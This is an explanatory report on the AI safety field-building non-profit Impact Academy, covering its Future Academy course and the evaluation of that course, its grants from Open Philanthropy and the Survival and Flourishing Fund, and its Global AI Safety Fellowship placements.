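# Impact Academy and the Global AI Safety Fellowship

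## What is Impact Academy, who founded it and who has paid for it?

Impact Academy is a non-profit organisation that runs fellowships for people from around the world who want to work on AI safety. Vilhelm Skoglund, Sebastian Schmidt and Lowe Lundin founded it in February 2023. They had been running Future Academy, a free six-month course for students and people early in their careers, since October 2022, and the course became the new organisation's first programme. In late 2024 Impact Academy opened applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship, which places people with technical training at AI safety organisations for three to six months.

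AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as working out how a model arrives at its answers. Another part, called AI governance, concerns laws and institutions. Impact Academy does field-building, which means bringing people, skills and money into a field rather than doing its research. The results of field-building therefore appear mostly in other organisations, which hire staff they would not otherwise have found.

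Effective altruism and longtermism help explain where the organisation came from. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its followers compare problems as different as malaria and nuclear war, and try to direct money and careers to where they will help most. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists think a catastrophe that ended civilisation would be far worse than its immediate death toll, because it would also prevent everything that might have come later. Many of them think advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe. Future Academy's teaching moved roughly from the principles of effective altruism to the moral importance of the future, and then to particular threats, including AI.

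### The founders and their plans for 2023

Future Academy's core team had five part-time members, who together worked about as many hours as two full-time staff. Skoglund was CEO, Schmidt was director of education, and Lundin was project manager and executive assistant, according to Impact Academy's own assessment of the course, *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*. The other two were Mimmi Thor, a communication and project assistant, and Krummi Kristjansson, an intern. Impact Academy was founded late in the course, after the third of its four weekend retreats.

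Impact Academy's stated purpose was broad at first and did not commit it to working on AI. In 2023 it introduced itself on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, as a "field-building and educational institution" that would help people become "world-class leaders, thinkers, and doers" who use their "careers and character" to solve the world's most pressing problems.

It planned two projects. One was a second Future Academy, which the founders had decided to run in a changed form. They planned to keep recruiting people who knew little about effective altruism or longtermism and who came from regions and groups the movement had mostly failed to reach. They wanted more participants from the global South, while still focusing to some extent on the Nordic countries. They were also considering early- and mid-career people, because other organisations in the movement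 seemed keen to hire those with at least three years' experience.

Impact Academy described its ideal mix of participants for such a flagship course. About 20 per cent would be people already moderately engaged in effective altruism who lacked mentors, time or funding. About 30 per cent would be people whose thinking was already close to the movement's and who might contribute a lot. The organisation called the remaining half "a bet". The founders also considered separate tracks for research and entrepreneurship, and thought a randomised controlled trial might be worth trying in 2024 or 2025.

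The other project was an AI governance fellowship, but the evaluation gives no details about it. It is unclear whether either project ever ran. At the end of 2024, Impact Academy was advertising a different programme.

### The turn to AI safety

By then the organisation had a much narrower mission. *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes Impact Academy as running "cutting-edge fellowships" so that "global talent" can contribute to the "safe and beneficial development of AI". Participants in 2023 were supposed to work out, with guidance, which problem most deserved their careers, but in 2024 Impact Academy had chosen the problem before anyone applied. It had also dropped the language about character and about creating the best possible future. It kept the idea of doing good through a career and the interest in recruiting worldwide.

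The change came between the evaluation, which the founders wrote after the course ended in April 2023, and the launch of the fellowship. Impact Academy gave no reason for it in the launch announcement, but the earlier material contains some hints. The planned governance fellowship was already an AI safety programme, and AI had taken up a fair part of Future Academy, where participants' projects included a study of public opinion about AI risk and a philosophical paper on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The founders had also urged the movement to try more ambitious experiments, including some without the EA label, and a fellowship presented simply as AI safety research fits that advice. Impact Academy seems to have expanded one part of its 2023 plans at the expense of the rest, rather than broken with them.

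Impact Academy's focus within AI safety also changed. In 2023 it planned a governance fellowship, but in 2024 it announced research placements for "exceptional STEM talent".

It is also unclear who leads Impact Academy now. Foresight Institute's short profile *Vilhelm Skoglund* describes him as CEO of a family office (a firm that manages one family's wealth) and president of the Astralis Foundation, where he works on projects to promote secure and beneficial AI. He also chairs the board of the FROS Foundation and oversees its strategy in several areas, including "enabling global talent". The profile doesn't mention a post at Impact Academy or connect any of these organizations with the academy's funding.

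### Who has paid for it

Two funders, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, have published grants to Impact Academy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large American grantmaker. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund organises rounds in which a group of advisers assesses applications and recommends grants, and it published the relevant results in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The table also includes a grant that passed through Impact Academy to another organisation.

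| Funder | Date | Amount | Recipient on paper | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | By 2023 | $62,000 | Stiftelsen Impact Academy | Future Academy |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2024 | $72,000 | Stiftelsen Impact Academy | General support of Impact Academy Limited |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $300,000, plus $36,000 | Impact Academy Limited | General support of the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a separate body |

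Open Philanthropy made its grant for a course that would introduce "promising talent to effective altruism and related ideas". It listed the grant under its work to build the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks, which are disasters that could threaten much of humanity. The $62,000 would have covered about 27 per cent of Future Academy's cost. Impact Academy thanked its funders in its evaluation of the course but did not name them, so it is unclear who paid for the rest.

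Tallinn's $72,000 came out of a more elaborate procedure, which the fund calls the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation"). Twelve recommenders took part in 2024. For every application, a recommender specified a marginal utility function, a curve that gives the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. The curve slopes down if, for example, the recommender thinks an organisation's first $50,000 is vital and its next $50,000 merely useful. The recommenders debated the applications and adjusted their curves during the round. Tallinn's own curves described how much he valued deferring to each recommender. Software used all the curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn could make some final changes to the amounts.

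The recommenders worked in three tracks, with six people in the Main Track and three each in the Fairness Track and the Freedom Track. The fund also created an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's curves with equal weight. Impact Academy's $72,000 all came from the Main Track, with nothing from the other two tracks or the artificial recommender. This is less significant than it might seem, because MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, got $639,000 and that also came only from the Main Track.

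Impact Academy's $72,000 grant was about 0.4 per cent of the $19.01 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in the round. The fund had apparently already paid $10,000 of it as a Speculation Grant, its term for money paid out before the main decisions. The fund cautioned that a few recommended grants might fall through for practical reasons, but the $72,000 still appears in its later list of recommendations. The grant was for "general support", which means that the fund did not tie it to any one programme. Impact Academy was recruiting for the fellowship at the time, which suggests that some of the money went there.

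The fund also worked out how it would have distributed more money, in the hope that other donors would step in. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists nothing more for Impact Academy from an extra $5 million, and $110,000 on top of its grant from an extra $10 million. So the recommenders thought Impact Academy could make good use of more than twice what it received, but they would have funded many other organisations first. MATS Research would have gained $220,000 from the smaller increase. The fund published only amounts of at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of what the applicant had asked for, so the smaller increase could have brought Impact Academy a sum too low to be listed.

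The two published grants for Impact Academy's own work total $134,000 and are probably not its only income. In 2023 Impact Academy wrote that it had already secured "significant funding" to set itself up and carry out ambitious projects that year and beyond, but it did not give the amount or name the donors. Neither published grant fits that description well, because Open Philanthropy's was for Future Academy and Tallinn's came only in the second half of 2024.

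### Two legal names

The grants went to two bodies, Stiftelsen Impact Academy and Impact Academy Limited. "Stiftelsen" means "the foundation" in Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. Impact Academy reported the cost of Future Academy in Swedish kronor as well as dollars, so Stiftelsen Impact Academy is probably a Swedish foundation. Impact Academy Limited is, judging by its name, a company. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended support for the company and listed the foundation as the "receiving charity", which takes the money on a project's behalf. The most likely explanation is that they are two parts of one organisation, with the foundation accepting donations for work that the company carries out. The grant lists do not show which of them employs the staff.

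In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $300,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub, with another $36,000 marked separately, and listed Impact Academy Limited as the receiving charity. This does not prove that the company is a charity, since the same column of the fund's list includes several ordinary businesses. The listing also does not make the hub an Impact Academy project. SCAI's *Miro Plueckebaum* (2025), a participant's biography from a Singapore conference on AI, names Plueckebaum as the hub's founder, and by the 2026 round the hub had its own company to receive grants. Impact Academy seems to have acted as a host for a young organisation that could not yet take the money directly.

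The $336,000 therefore doesn't count toward Impact Academy's income. The fund recommended no funding for Impact Academy's own work in 2025 or 2026, but its lists include only successful applicants, so they don't show whether Impact Academy applied.

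## What was Future Academy, and did it change its participants' careers?

Future Academy ran from October 2022 to April 2023. Its organisers wanted to find promising people who were new to effective altruism and help them plan careers that would do more good. About 400 people applied, 25 started and 21 finished.

The course centred on four weekend retreats. For each one, Impact Academy assigned the participants, whom it called fellows, 15 to 20 hours of books, papers, podcasts and videos. At the retreats they went to lectures and workshops and talked one-to-one with each other and with the speakers, who included Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford. The fellows also had monthly online events and six sessions each with a coach.

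Between the third retreat, in late January, and the last one, in April, the fellows worked on projects of their own choosing with a mentor from a relevant field. The organisers told them not to worry much about whether such a short project did any good directly, since it was meant to teach them something and help with their later plans. One fellow used the project to apply for PhDs in ethics and longtermism, and got offers. A panel of judges awarded $20,000 to the best projects, and the course ended with a trip to EAGx Nordics, an effective altruism conference for about 500 people.

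### Who took part, and what it cost

The organisers turned away dozens of applicants because they were already highly engaged in effective altruism. Of the 25 people who started, 88 per cent had spent less than 100 hours on the movement's ideas and had never been to a meet-up. Forty per cent came from Southern and Eastern Europe, one of the regions Impact Academy thought the movement had neglected. The fellows were 24 years old on average, compared with 29 in a 2020 survey of the wider movement. Women made up 56 per cent of the fellows and 27 per cent of the movement, while students made up 72 per cent of the fellows and 32 per cent of the movement. Future Academy therefore reached the newcomers its organisers were looking for, and this is its best-supported result because it rests on a simple count of participants.

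The course cost $229,726 including salaries, or about $11,000 for each fellow who finished. Whether it was worth the money depends on what the fellows did afterwards, which Impact Academy tried to estimate with its own score.

### How Impact Academy scored careers

The expected career contribution (ECC) is a score for how much good a person's career is likely to do. Schmidt's *Description of primary metric* sets out a scale of 0, 1, 2, 10, 20, 100 and 1,000, plus a category below zero for people who seem likely to do harm. A person with a sustained interest in doing good but no concrete plans gets a 1. A 2 is for someone who may soon be able to do junior work on an important problem but "could go either way". A 10 is for someone who already does such work, or who has a better than 10 per cent chance of reaching 100. A score of 100 is for a fairly senior person with a decade or more of relevant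 work. The large gaps between scores reflect a belief that a few careers do far more good than the rest.

Staff scored each fellow at the start, mostly from the application forms, and again at the end. They looked first at visible results such as jobs, theses and career plans. They then adjusted the score for the fellow's reasoning, morality, personal development and ability to excel, and for any "red flags". They judged these partly from conversations, mentors' comments and intuition.

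The next step was to estimate counterfactual impact, the part of the change that would not have happened without the course. Staff chose one of four shares (0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1) after asking the fellow for an estimate too. The counterfactual expected career contribution (CECC) is the rise in the person's ECC multiplied by that share. Impact Academy's example is an imaginary fellow called Alice, who goes from 2 to 10 and owes about a tenth of the change to the course:

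(10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8

The fellows' CECC scores totaled 22.8, at a cost of about $10,000 per point. If the scale is taken literally, that total is worth a bit less than a quarter of one fairly senior career, and a whole career would cost about $1 million.

About four fellows accounted for most of the total. A fellow who rises from 1 to 10 adds 4.5 points if the course gets half the credit, so four such fellows would account for 18 of the 22.8 points. If staff had chosen a share of 0.1 instead of 0.5 for those four, the total would have been 8.4 and each point would have cost about $27,000. The list of shares has no option between 0.1 and 0.5, so the headline figure depends heavily on a few rough judgements.

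Even a score of 10 partly reflected what a fellow was expected to do later. Impact Academy published a case study of one fellow who got a 10, a 23-year-old from Eastern Europe who had planned to manage ecosystem restoration projects. During the course he wrote a master's thesis on how food supplies hold up in pandemics. His plans had changed, but he did not yet have a job that fit them. He hoped to join a start-up working on an existential risk (one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future) or, failing that, to manage operations at an organisation close to the movement.

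Impact Academy's summary on the EA Forum also mistakenly reports "11 fellows with a CECC score of 2", and the full evaluation repeats the error in its opening pages. Those scores would add up to 22 points, leaving 0.8 for everyone else, including the four people who made up most of the total. The evaluation's detailed table shows that eleven fellows finished with an *ECC* of 2, before any adjustment for where they started or the course's share of the credit.

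### The comparison with rejected applicants

Impact Academy also looked at what happened to people who did not get in, which is rare in this field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, not including Future Academy, and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind.

The control group was the 30 best applicants the organisers had rejected at the final stage, excluding those already heavily involved in effective altruism. Impact Academy offered each a $20 gift card to complete a survey, and 14 did. Four of the 14 had done something roughly similar to Future Academy, such as another fellowship or a local careers course.

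Staff searched the 14 answers for signs of interest in the problems they considered most important, found four promising people and looked them up on LinkedIn. They gave two a 10 and two a 2. They assumed that half of the other ten would score 1 and half 0, then multiplied everything by 1.5 to match the 21 fellows who had finished. The last row of the table below shows the scores this method should produce.

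| Group | People | 10s | 2s | 1s | 0s | Total ECC | ECC per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows, start | 25 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 28 | 1.12 |
| Fellows, end | 25 | 5 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 79 | 3.16 |
| Controls, as published | 21 (scaled up from 14) | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 46.5 | 2.21 |
| Controls, as described | 14 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 29 | 2.07 |

Impact Academy reported that the controls scored about 40 per cent lower than the fellows, based on totals of 46.5 and 79. But the fellows' total covers all 25 people who started, while the control total covers only 21. Per head, the gap is 30 per cent. Leaving out the four fellows who quit could bring it back to 40 per cent if they had the lowest scores, but that would be unfair to the controls, since some of them might have quit too.

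Another mistake makes the course look slightly worse. Two controls scored 2, and scaling should make that three controls, but the published table has five. With that corrected, the controls average 2.07 and the gap is 34 per cent.

None of these percentages means much with so few people. If one more of the 14 controls had ended with a 10, the published control average would have been about 2.9 instead of 2.21, closing most of the gap with the fellows' 3.16. Five of 25 fellows and two of 14 controls ended with a 10, a difference that could easily be luck.

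The controls also had no starting score. The organisers had chosen the fellows over them, presumably because they thought the fellows more promising, so there might have been a gap between the groups before the course began. Impact Academy had the controls' application forms and could have used them to roughly estimate their starting scores.

If the two groups did start level, the course would deserve roughly half the credit for the fellows' progress, because the fellows gained about two points each and the controls gained about one without it. Staff had reached a similar estimate by another method, crediting the course with 22.8 points, or 45 per cent, of the fellows' combined rise of 51. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent, because the same staff did all the scoring. They had also known the fellows for six months, while they knew most of the controls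 only from a form. Impact Academy admitted that it was "obviously biased" and said it would have liked to hand the work to someone else.

Another problem is that 16 of the 30 rejected finalists who served as controls never replied. At least 85 per cent of the fellows answered each survey, compared with 47 per cent of the controls, and nobody knows whether those who didn't reply were doing better or worse than the rest. Research on other career programmes has had the same problem. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports some encouraging differences between people who used a service and a control group, but warns that the groups dropped out of the research at different rates. Thomas-Walters suggests relying on outcomes that anyone can look up, such as whether a person works in the field. Impact Academy could have done this for all 30 rejected finalists.

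### Satisfaction, contacts and well-being

When asked how likely they were to recommend the course, the fellows gave an average score of 9.6 out of 10. The controls gave 6.7 to whatever they had done instead, but for most of them that was nothing like Future Academy, so the comparison is not very informative. Impact Academy pointed out that the fellows may also have scored the course generously because they knew the organisers.

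Ninety-two per cent of the fellows said they had changed their career plans in a way that would do more good. So did 71 per cent of the control group, though few of them had done a similar programme. Ambitious people in their early twenties often seem to revise their plans in this direction anyway. Impact Academy acknowledged that the narrow gap weakened its case somewhat.

The difference in contacts was much wider. Fellows started with an average of three people they could ask for good advice or a favour and gained about 14 more through the course, while the controls gained about three. This result is believable, since people who spend four weekends together will almost inevitably make new contacts, but it does not show whether those contacts led to anything.

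Impact Academy also measured well-being before and after the course, and reported significant improvements on two of four measures. It gave the size of each change as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

Psychological well-being, which includes purpose and good relationships, rose from 37.4 to 41.9 (*g* = 0.72, p = 0.02). The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if there were no real effect. A measure of good and bad feelings changed little relative to its spread (*g* = 0.13). The fellows' rating of their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 stayed at 6.6.

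The other significant result, and the largest (*g* = 0.96, p = 0.004), came from questions that staff had adapted from a theory of motivation, and these hardly measured well-being. Fellows answered whether a career protecting the long-term future fitted their values, whether they felt able to pursue one, and whether they felt connected to people who did. They felt much more capable and connected by the end, but their answers about values changed only a little. This suggests that the course made longtermist careers seem more achievable without making them much more appealing.

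Only one of the three well-being measures showed a statistically significant gain, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for running several tests. The controls did not answer these questions either. Impact Academy's figures do not support its statement that the fellows "appeared to have gotten happier because of the program".

It also credited the coaching with part of the improvement. Fellows said on average that coaching had made them 30.5 per cent more involved in the rest of the course, though it is hard to know what they meant by such a percentage. Staff and fellows ranked the projects, the lectures and workshops, and time with speakers and other fellows highest, coaching and mentoring in the middle, and the readings lowest.

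### What went wrong

Impact Academy disclosed that three fellows, one in seven of those who finished, had complained about one of the organisers. They found the organiser too pushy about effective altruism, unprofessional and judgmental, and said this had made them uncomfortable and less inclined to get involved with the movement. This was a serious problem for a course meant to introduce newcomers to these ideas. A survey question about negative effects had turned up only one complaint, about stress and travelling.

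The team sought advice from about ten people and considered letting the organiser go. They kept the organiser, who had written a convincing plan for improvement, but resolved to change the organiser's position at once if it happened again. They also decided that future programmes should have someone responsible for participants' welfare and an easier way to give anonymous feedback.

The other problems were more ordinary. Four people dropped out, mostly because they were too busy or the course did not suit them. Three of the remaining 21 never handed in a project, and some fellows and mentors did not get on well. The course had too much lecturing, and nobody had tested the workshop exercises beforehand. Recruitment was also unsystematic. At least three participants came through paid advertising, which had a budget of $2,000, and the organisers concluded that they should have spent more on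 it.

### Can several organisations claim the same career?

In a comment on Impact Academy's forum summary, a reader named Riley raised a field-wide problem with estimating cost-effectiveness. Suppose a careers programme interests someone in AI safety, a second organisation trains them, and a third employs them to do research. Each can credit itself with the whole career, count only its own costs, and conclude that it got good value for money. Riley argued that all three estimates would be too favourable, because each ignores what the other two contributed and spent.

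Schmidt replied that CECC "explicitly attempts to take this into account", and went through the Alice example again. This answers only part of the objection, because the counterfactual share stops Impact Academy from claiming changes that would have happened anyway, but does not stop two organisations from claiming the same change. If Alice rose from 2 to 10, but would have stayed at 2 had she missed either Future Academy or a later training programme, each programme could truthfully claim all eight points, and together they would report 16.

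Neither estimate would be wrong. A donor deciding whether to keep Future Academy going should count all eight points if the training programme will exist regardless. But it would be a mistake to add up the claims of several programmes, or to treat $10,000 a point as the full cost of the result. Riley was right about the costs, because that figure excludes what later organisations must spend before a promising 24-year-old becomes a productive researcher.

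The score also ignores who would otherwise have filled the job. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement makes a field bigger only if the person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. CECC accounts for the first condition at most.

### The missing follow-up

Impact Academy scored the fellows as the course ended, although it expected most of the effects to take a year or two to appear. It planned to survey them again in December 2023 and check their LinkedIn profiles, which would have shown whether the fellows with a 10 had found the jobs they were looking for. The plan did not include the controls.

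There is no sign that the follow-up took place. The EA Forum account SebastianSchmidt, which published the evaluation summary in July 2023, lists several later posts, including one on altruists' mental health and another on a careers course in India, but none on the fellows' progress. Impact Academy may have done the survey without publishing the results.

The randomised trial that Impact Academy considered for 2024 or 2025 seems not to have happened either. The small number of participants would have been a bigger obstacle than money. If the true rates of 10s were 20 per cent with the course and 14 per cent without it, a trial would need nearly 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and Future Academy took 25. Money was probably not the obstacle, at least at first, since Impact Academy's *Brief Theory of Change and Plans* puts the "significant funding"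 mentioned in the evaluation at more than $3 million.

The second Future Academy, which Impact Academy planned to hold in India, was the obvious opportunity for a trial. The initiative it is known to have backed there in 2024 was Axiom Futures, which offered Indians with strong technical skills a two-month research fellowship and an online course on careers in AI safety. According to Lundin, Impact Academy has since changed its name to SteadRise. SteadRise now describes its work as finding and supporting "experienced talent" for AI safety.

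## How does the Global AI Safety Fellowship work, and what is known of its results?

Impact Academy accepted applications until 31 December 2024 for what was apparently the first round of the Global AI Safety Fellowship. It expected fellows to start their full-time placements in February or March 2025. Unlike Future Academy, the fellowship was for people who could already write software or do machine learning research, and it offered them a way to join a particular employer.

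The Indian pilot fellowship that Impact Academy backed earlier in 2024 was similar but smaller. Students and professionals did a technical project with mentors from AI safety labs, and Axiom Futures gave them a stipend, housing and office space in Bangalore, and a funded week in London. They spent most of their time in Bangalore, whereas Impact Academy wanted each global fellow to work in the host's office. According to Axiom Futures' *Announcing open applications for the AI Safety Careers Course India 2024!*, the online careers course ran for eight to ten weeks and was also open to Indians living abroad.

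### How Impact Academy looked for candidates

Impact Academy advertised for part-time recruiters to look for candidates in their own regions. Its advertisement, *Talent Identification Advisor*, offered $30 an hour and suggested 10 to 12 hours a week for up to eight weeks, which comes to between $2,400 and $2,880 for the full eight weeks. Recruiters would also get $2,000 for each new candidate selected for a placement. Members of the public could earn the same amount by referring someone who was selected.

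The recruiters' bonus, unlike the public offer, required that the candidate not already be in Impact Academy's database. This was a crude test of counterfactual impact, since it ruled out people Impact Academy had already found but not those who would have entered AI safety on their own.

Recruiters could try mathematics societies, professional networks, olympiad communities, university alumni and effective altruism groups. A second version of Impact Academy's *Talent Identification Advisor*, on the careers site Escape the City, lists Singapore, India, Hong Kong, South Korea, Hungary, Romania, Morocco and South Africa among places of particular interest.

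Impact Academy's descriptions of its ideal candidate varied. The table compares its EA Forum post and its advert for recruiters with a fuller version of the call, listed on a scholarship site as *Impact Academy Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2024).

| | Forum post | Scholarship listing | Recruiters' advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | More than a year of relevant professional experience | For example, more than a year of software engineering at a leading technology firm | More than a year in a machine learning role at a big technology or quantitative trading firm |
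| Machine learning | University courses, significant research projects or publications | For example, a research paper as first author | First author of a paper in a top publication, or a best-paper award at a top conference |
| Academic record | Outstanding achievements in academic work or elsewhere | For example, the 99th percentile in a standardised test | An olympiad medal, the 99.9th percentile in a very competitive entrance exam, or a degree from one of the region's best technical universities |

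Recruiters had the most demanding version of the criteria. They were looking for exam results in the top 0.1 per cent, while the top 1 per cent was enough for the scholarship listing. These criteria were only rough indicators, and Impact Academy encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet all of them. It also told recruiters that it would consider promising students. Candidates had to be at least 18 in January 2025.

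Interest in AI safety mattered much less than technical ability. Recruiters were to look for "at least a mild to moderate interest" in the subject and some motivation to learn more. Like Future Academy, the fellowship was therefore open to newcomers, but to a much narrower group.

### From application to placement

Impact Academy reviewed applications as they arrived and invited the candidates it liked to a selection process of four to six weeks. Ogar lists "expert-led technical assessments and interview preparation" among the benefits for fellows. The interview preparation suggests that the partners held their own interviews and had the final say over whom they hosted, although Impact Academy did not state this explicitly.

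The package also included a bootcamp on AI safety with individual mentoring. The bootcamp probably came before the placement, since an olympiad medallist or a trading-firm engineer might know machine learning well but be new to safety research. During the fellowship, Impact Academy's staff would hold one-to-one coaching calls with the fellows, as they had at Future Academy.

Each fellow was to agree on an exact start date with the host. Someone who applied as late as 31 December would have finished selection between 28 January and 11 February, leaving at most about two months for the bootcamp, a visa and a move abroad before the end of March.

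Visas were likely to be a common problem. According to andpurpose.world's *Call for Grant Applications*, a third-party summary of the call, the placements were in the United States, Britain and Canada, while the recruiters targeted only other regions. Impact Academy promised that fellows whose visas were late could work from "our shared offices at global AI safety hubs", but did not name the hubs. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, which later received donations through Impact Academy, would fit the description, but there is no confirmation that any fellow worked there.

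This fallback would have let fellows continue their projects, but a fellow in a shared office on another continent has fewer chances to learn how a research team works or to impress the people who might offer a job. For someone who never got the visa, the placement would have been much like remote work with a mentor.

Impact Academy promised a "comprehensive financial package" for salary, living expenses and research costs, with pay that was "competitive" and "tailored to your location", but it published no amounts. It is unclear whether "location" meant the fellow's home or the host's city, which would make a large difference to someone moving from Bangalore to Berkeley. It is also unclear whether the hosts paid any of the cost.

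The prospect of a job afterwards was a large part of the offer. Impact Academy wrote at the top of its post that there "may be opportunities" to continue full-time, depending on performance and whether fellow and host suited each other. Further down the same post, it promised "reliable opportunities" to fellows who did well. The first version is easier to believe, because Impact Academy did not control its partners' hiring and had no earlier round to judge from.

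### The placement partners

The forum post names four example placement partners, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and FAR.AI, a research non-profit. CHAI's researchers include Ben Plaut, who studies how AI models handle unfamiliar inputs, according to the centre's *Our People* page. FAR.AI's founder, Adam Gleave, did his PhD at CHAI. On Schmidt Sciences' page *Kellin Pelrine*, the FAR.AI researcher says his teams' main subjects include red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), persuasion, and the safety of models that anyone can download.

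The other two were in Britain. Conjecture is a London company that works on keeping AI systems under human control. The UK AI Safety Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and supports safety research. It took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025, around the time the first fellows were due to start. It has since set up the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began with over £15 million and has grown to £27 million with help from other governments, companies and charities.

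Some versions of the call include Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal. The Escape the City advert lists Mila but leaves out the British institute, while andpurpose.world lists all five organisations. Mila was also in the original version of Impact Academy's post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, but is missing from the later text. Impact Academy may have lost Mila as a partner or never had a firm agreement with it. Mila could also have remained a partner, since Impact Academy was naming only "some of" them. Without Mila, the fellowship would have no known host in Canada.

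FAR.AI had the best-documented connection with Impact Academy. The people Axiom Futures introduced on its page about the Indian programmes included Pelrine, who was also a doctoral student at Mila, and Taufeeque, an engineer who worked at FAR.AI while managing research for Axiom Futures. These ties make a working partnership plausible, but they predate the fellowship and do not show that FAR.AI took a fellow.

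### Criticism on LessWrong

When Impact Academy advertised the fellowship on LessWrong, some readers downvoted the post. One reader who was thinking of applying noticed the downvotes and asked whether the programme was reputable. An organiser replied that they suspected the account's original username had put people off, and linked to three Twitter posts in which people from the partner organisations had shared the call for applications. Those posts were better evidence than Impact Academy's own list that at least some partners had agreed to take part. A commenter, possibly the same reader, found the answer convincing and planned to apply.

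Another commenter was more critical, calling the post "salesy" and objecting that Impact Academy had published it from an organisational account. The commenter also disputed the claim that fellows would work with "the world's leading AI safety organisations", and said that only FAR.AI among the listed partners might deserve that title and that there was something wrong with trying to award it at all.

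The same commenter complained that it was unclear whether Impact Academy used "AI safety" to mean existential risk or nearer-term problems such as bias, filter bubbles and censorship. The commenter thought work on the nearer-term problems was usually harmful, and at best much less valuable than work on existential risk.

The organisers conceded much of this. They had meant the opening to be eye-catching and denied that it was dishonest, but agreed they could have been more careful with the word "leading". They said that using an organisational account was a sincere mistake and that they would consider making the programme's scope clearer in future adverts.

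On LessWrong, Impact Academy changed "the world's leading AI safety organisations" to "leading AI safety organisations", but it still promised work with "some of the world's leading AI safety labs and research institutions" in the summary at the top. It left the original phrase in place on the EA Forum.

The complaint about scope was the more useful one, because the answer might affect whether a person should apply. Impact Academy had already given a fairly clear answer in its advert for recruiters, which mentioned careers that "mitigate global catastrophic risks" and research on technical safety and alignment. Applicants read only about "the risks from advanced AI systems", a much vaguer phrase. Still, the commenter's division does not fit all the partners neatly. FAR.AI works on persuasion and misuse as well as on the danger that people will lose control of AI, and a fellow there could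 easily have worked on a project relevant to both.

### What is known of the results

Almost all the public evidence describes what Impact Academy intended to do. No figures for the number of applicants or fellows have been found, nor have any fellows' names, countries, hosts, papers or later jobs. It is unclear whether Impact Academy ran another round in 2025 or 2026, or whether the fellowship still exists under the name SteadRise.

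That is weak evidence that the placements never happened. Some material may have moved or disappeared when the organisation changed its name, and a reader of the forum post commented that the link to the fellowship's website was broken. Hosts could also have listed a fellow as a visiting researcher or engineer without saying who had arranged the visit. Their staff pages are not always up to date either. CHAI's still has an invitation to apply in autumn 2024 for a PhD place, which predates the fellowship's planned start.

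The fellowship's results should be easier to check than Future Academy's, because the CECC scores rested on staff judgement, whereas placements can be verified. If a host then hired a fellow, an outside organisation had judged the person worth paying with its own money. Even a short list of fellows, hosts and later jobs would be more informative than the CECC scores.

It would be harder to work out how much credit Impact Academy deserved. A first author at a top machine learning conference who has also worked for a big technology firm might well get a job at FAR.AI without help. The higher Impact Academy set its requirements, the more likely its fellows were to succeed with or without the fellowship.

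Impact Academy's best answer to this is probably its choice of regions. A gifted programmer in Morocco or Romania may never have met anyone who works on AI safety, and may not know that such jobs exist. The fellowship could have greatly changed the careers of any such people it recruited. But if most fellows had already been applying to AI safety organisations, it mainly gave them money and saved the hosts some recruiting. Impact Academy could have learned which was closer to the truth by asking fellows what other offers they had and checking what became of finalists whom no partner took.

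### Comparison with MATS and Pivotal

MATS and Pivotal bring fellows together in a cohort and find them mentors at other organisations, whereas Impact Academy planned to send each fellow to a host organisation. MATS ran its autumn 2026 programme in Berkeley and London from 28 September to 4 December. Pivotal's seventh cohort, described in *AI Safety Research Fellow*, spent nine weeks in London earlier in the year. A cohort gives fellows colleagues at the same stage and a fixed end date, while a host can watch a fellow work for up to six months before deciding whether to offer a job. Fellows can work with the same people under either approach, because the Pivotal mentors listed in *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* include staff of FAR.AI and the UK institute, two of Impact Academy's partners.

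| | Global AI Safety Fellowship | MATS | Pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three to six months | About ten weeks | Nine weeks |
| Workplace | The host's office | MATS's offices | A shared office in London |
| Pay | No published amount | $5,000 a month | £6,000 to £8,000 in total |
| Research costs | Covered, with no published amount | $8,000 a month for computing | At least £2,500 for computing |
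| Published results | None found | 446 researchers supported | About 70 per cent of recent fellows on funded extensions |

At MATS's rate of pay, a three- to six-month placement would cost $15,000 to $30,000, excluding travel, research and staff time. Jaan Tallinn's $72,000 grant would have paid for two to four such placements, though Impact Academy had other funding.

The published results for MATS and Pivotal also have limits. Ryan Kidd of MATS gives a figure of 446, which counts everyone its programmes have supported, whatever they did next. Pivotal's 70 per cent is the share of recent fellows who continued their research in an extension of up to six months, so it doesn't measure how many found jobs.

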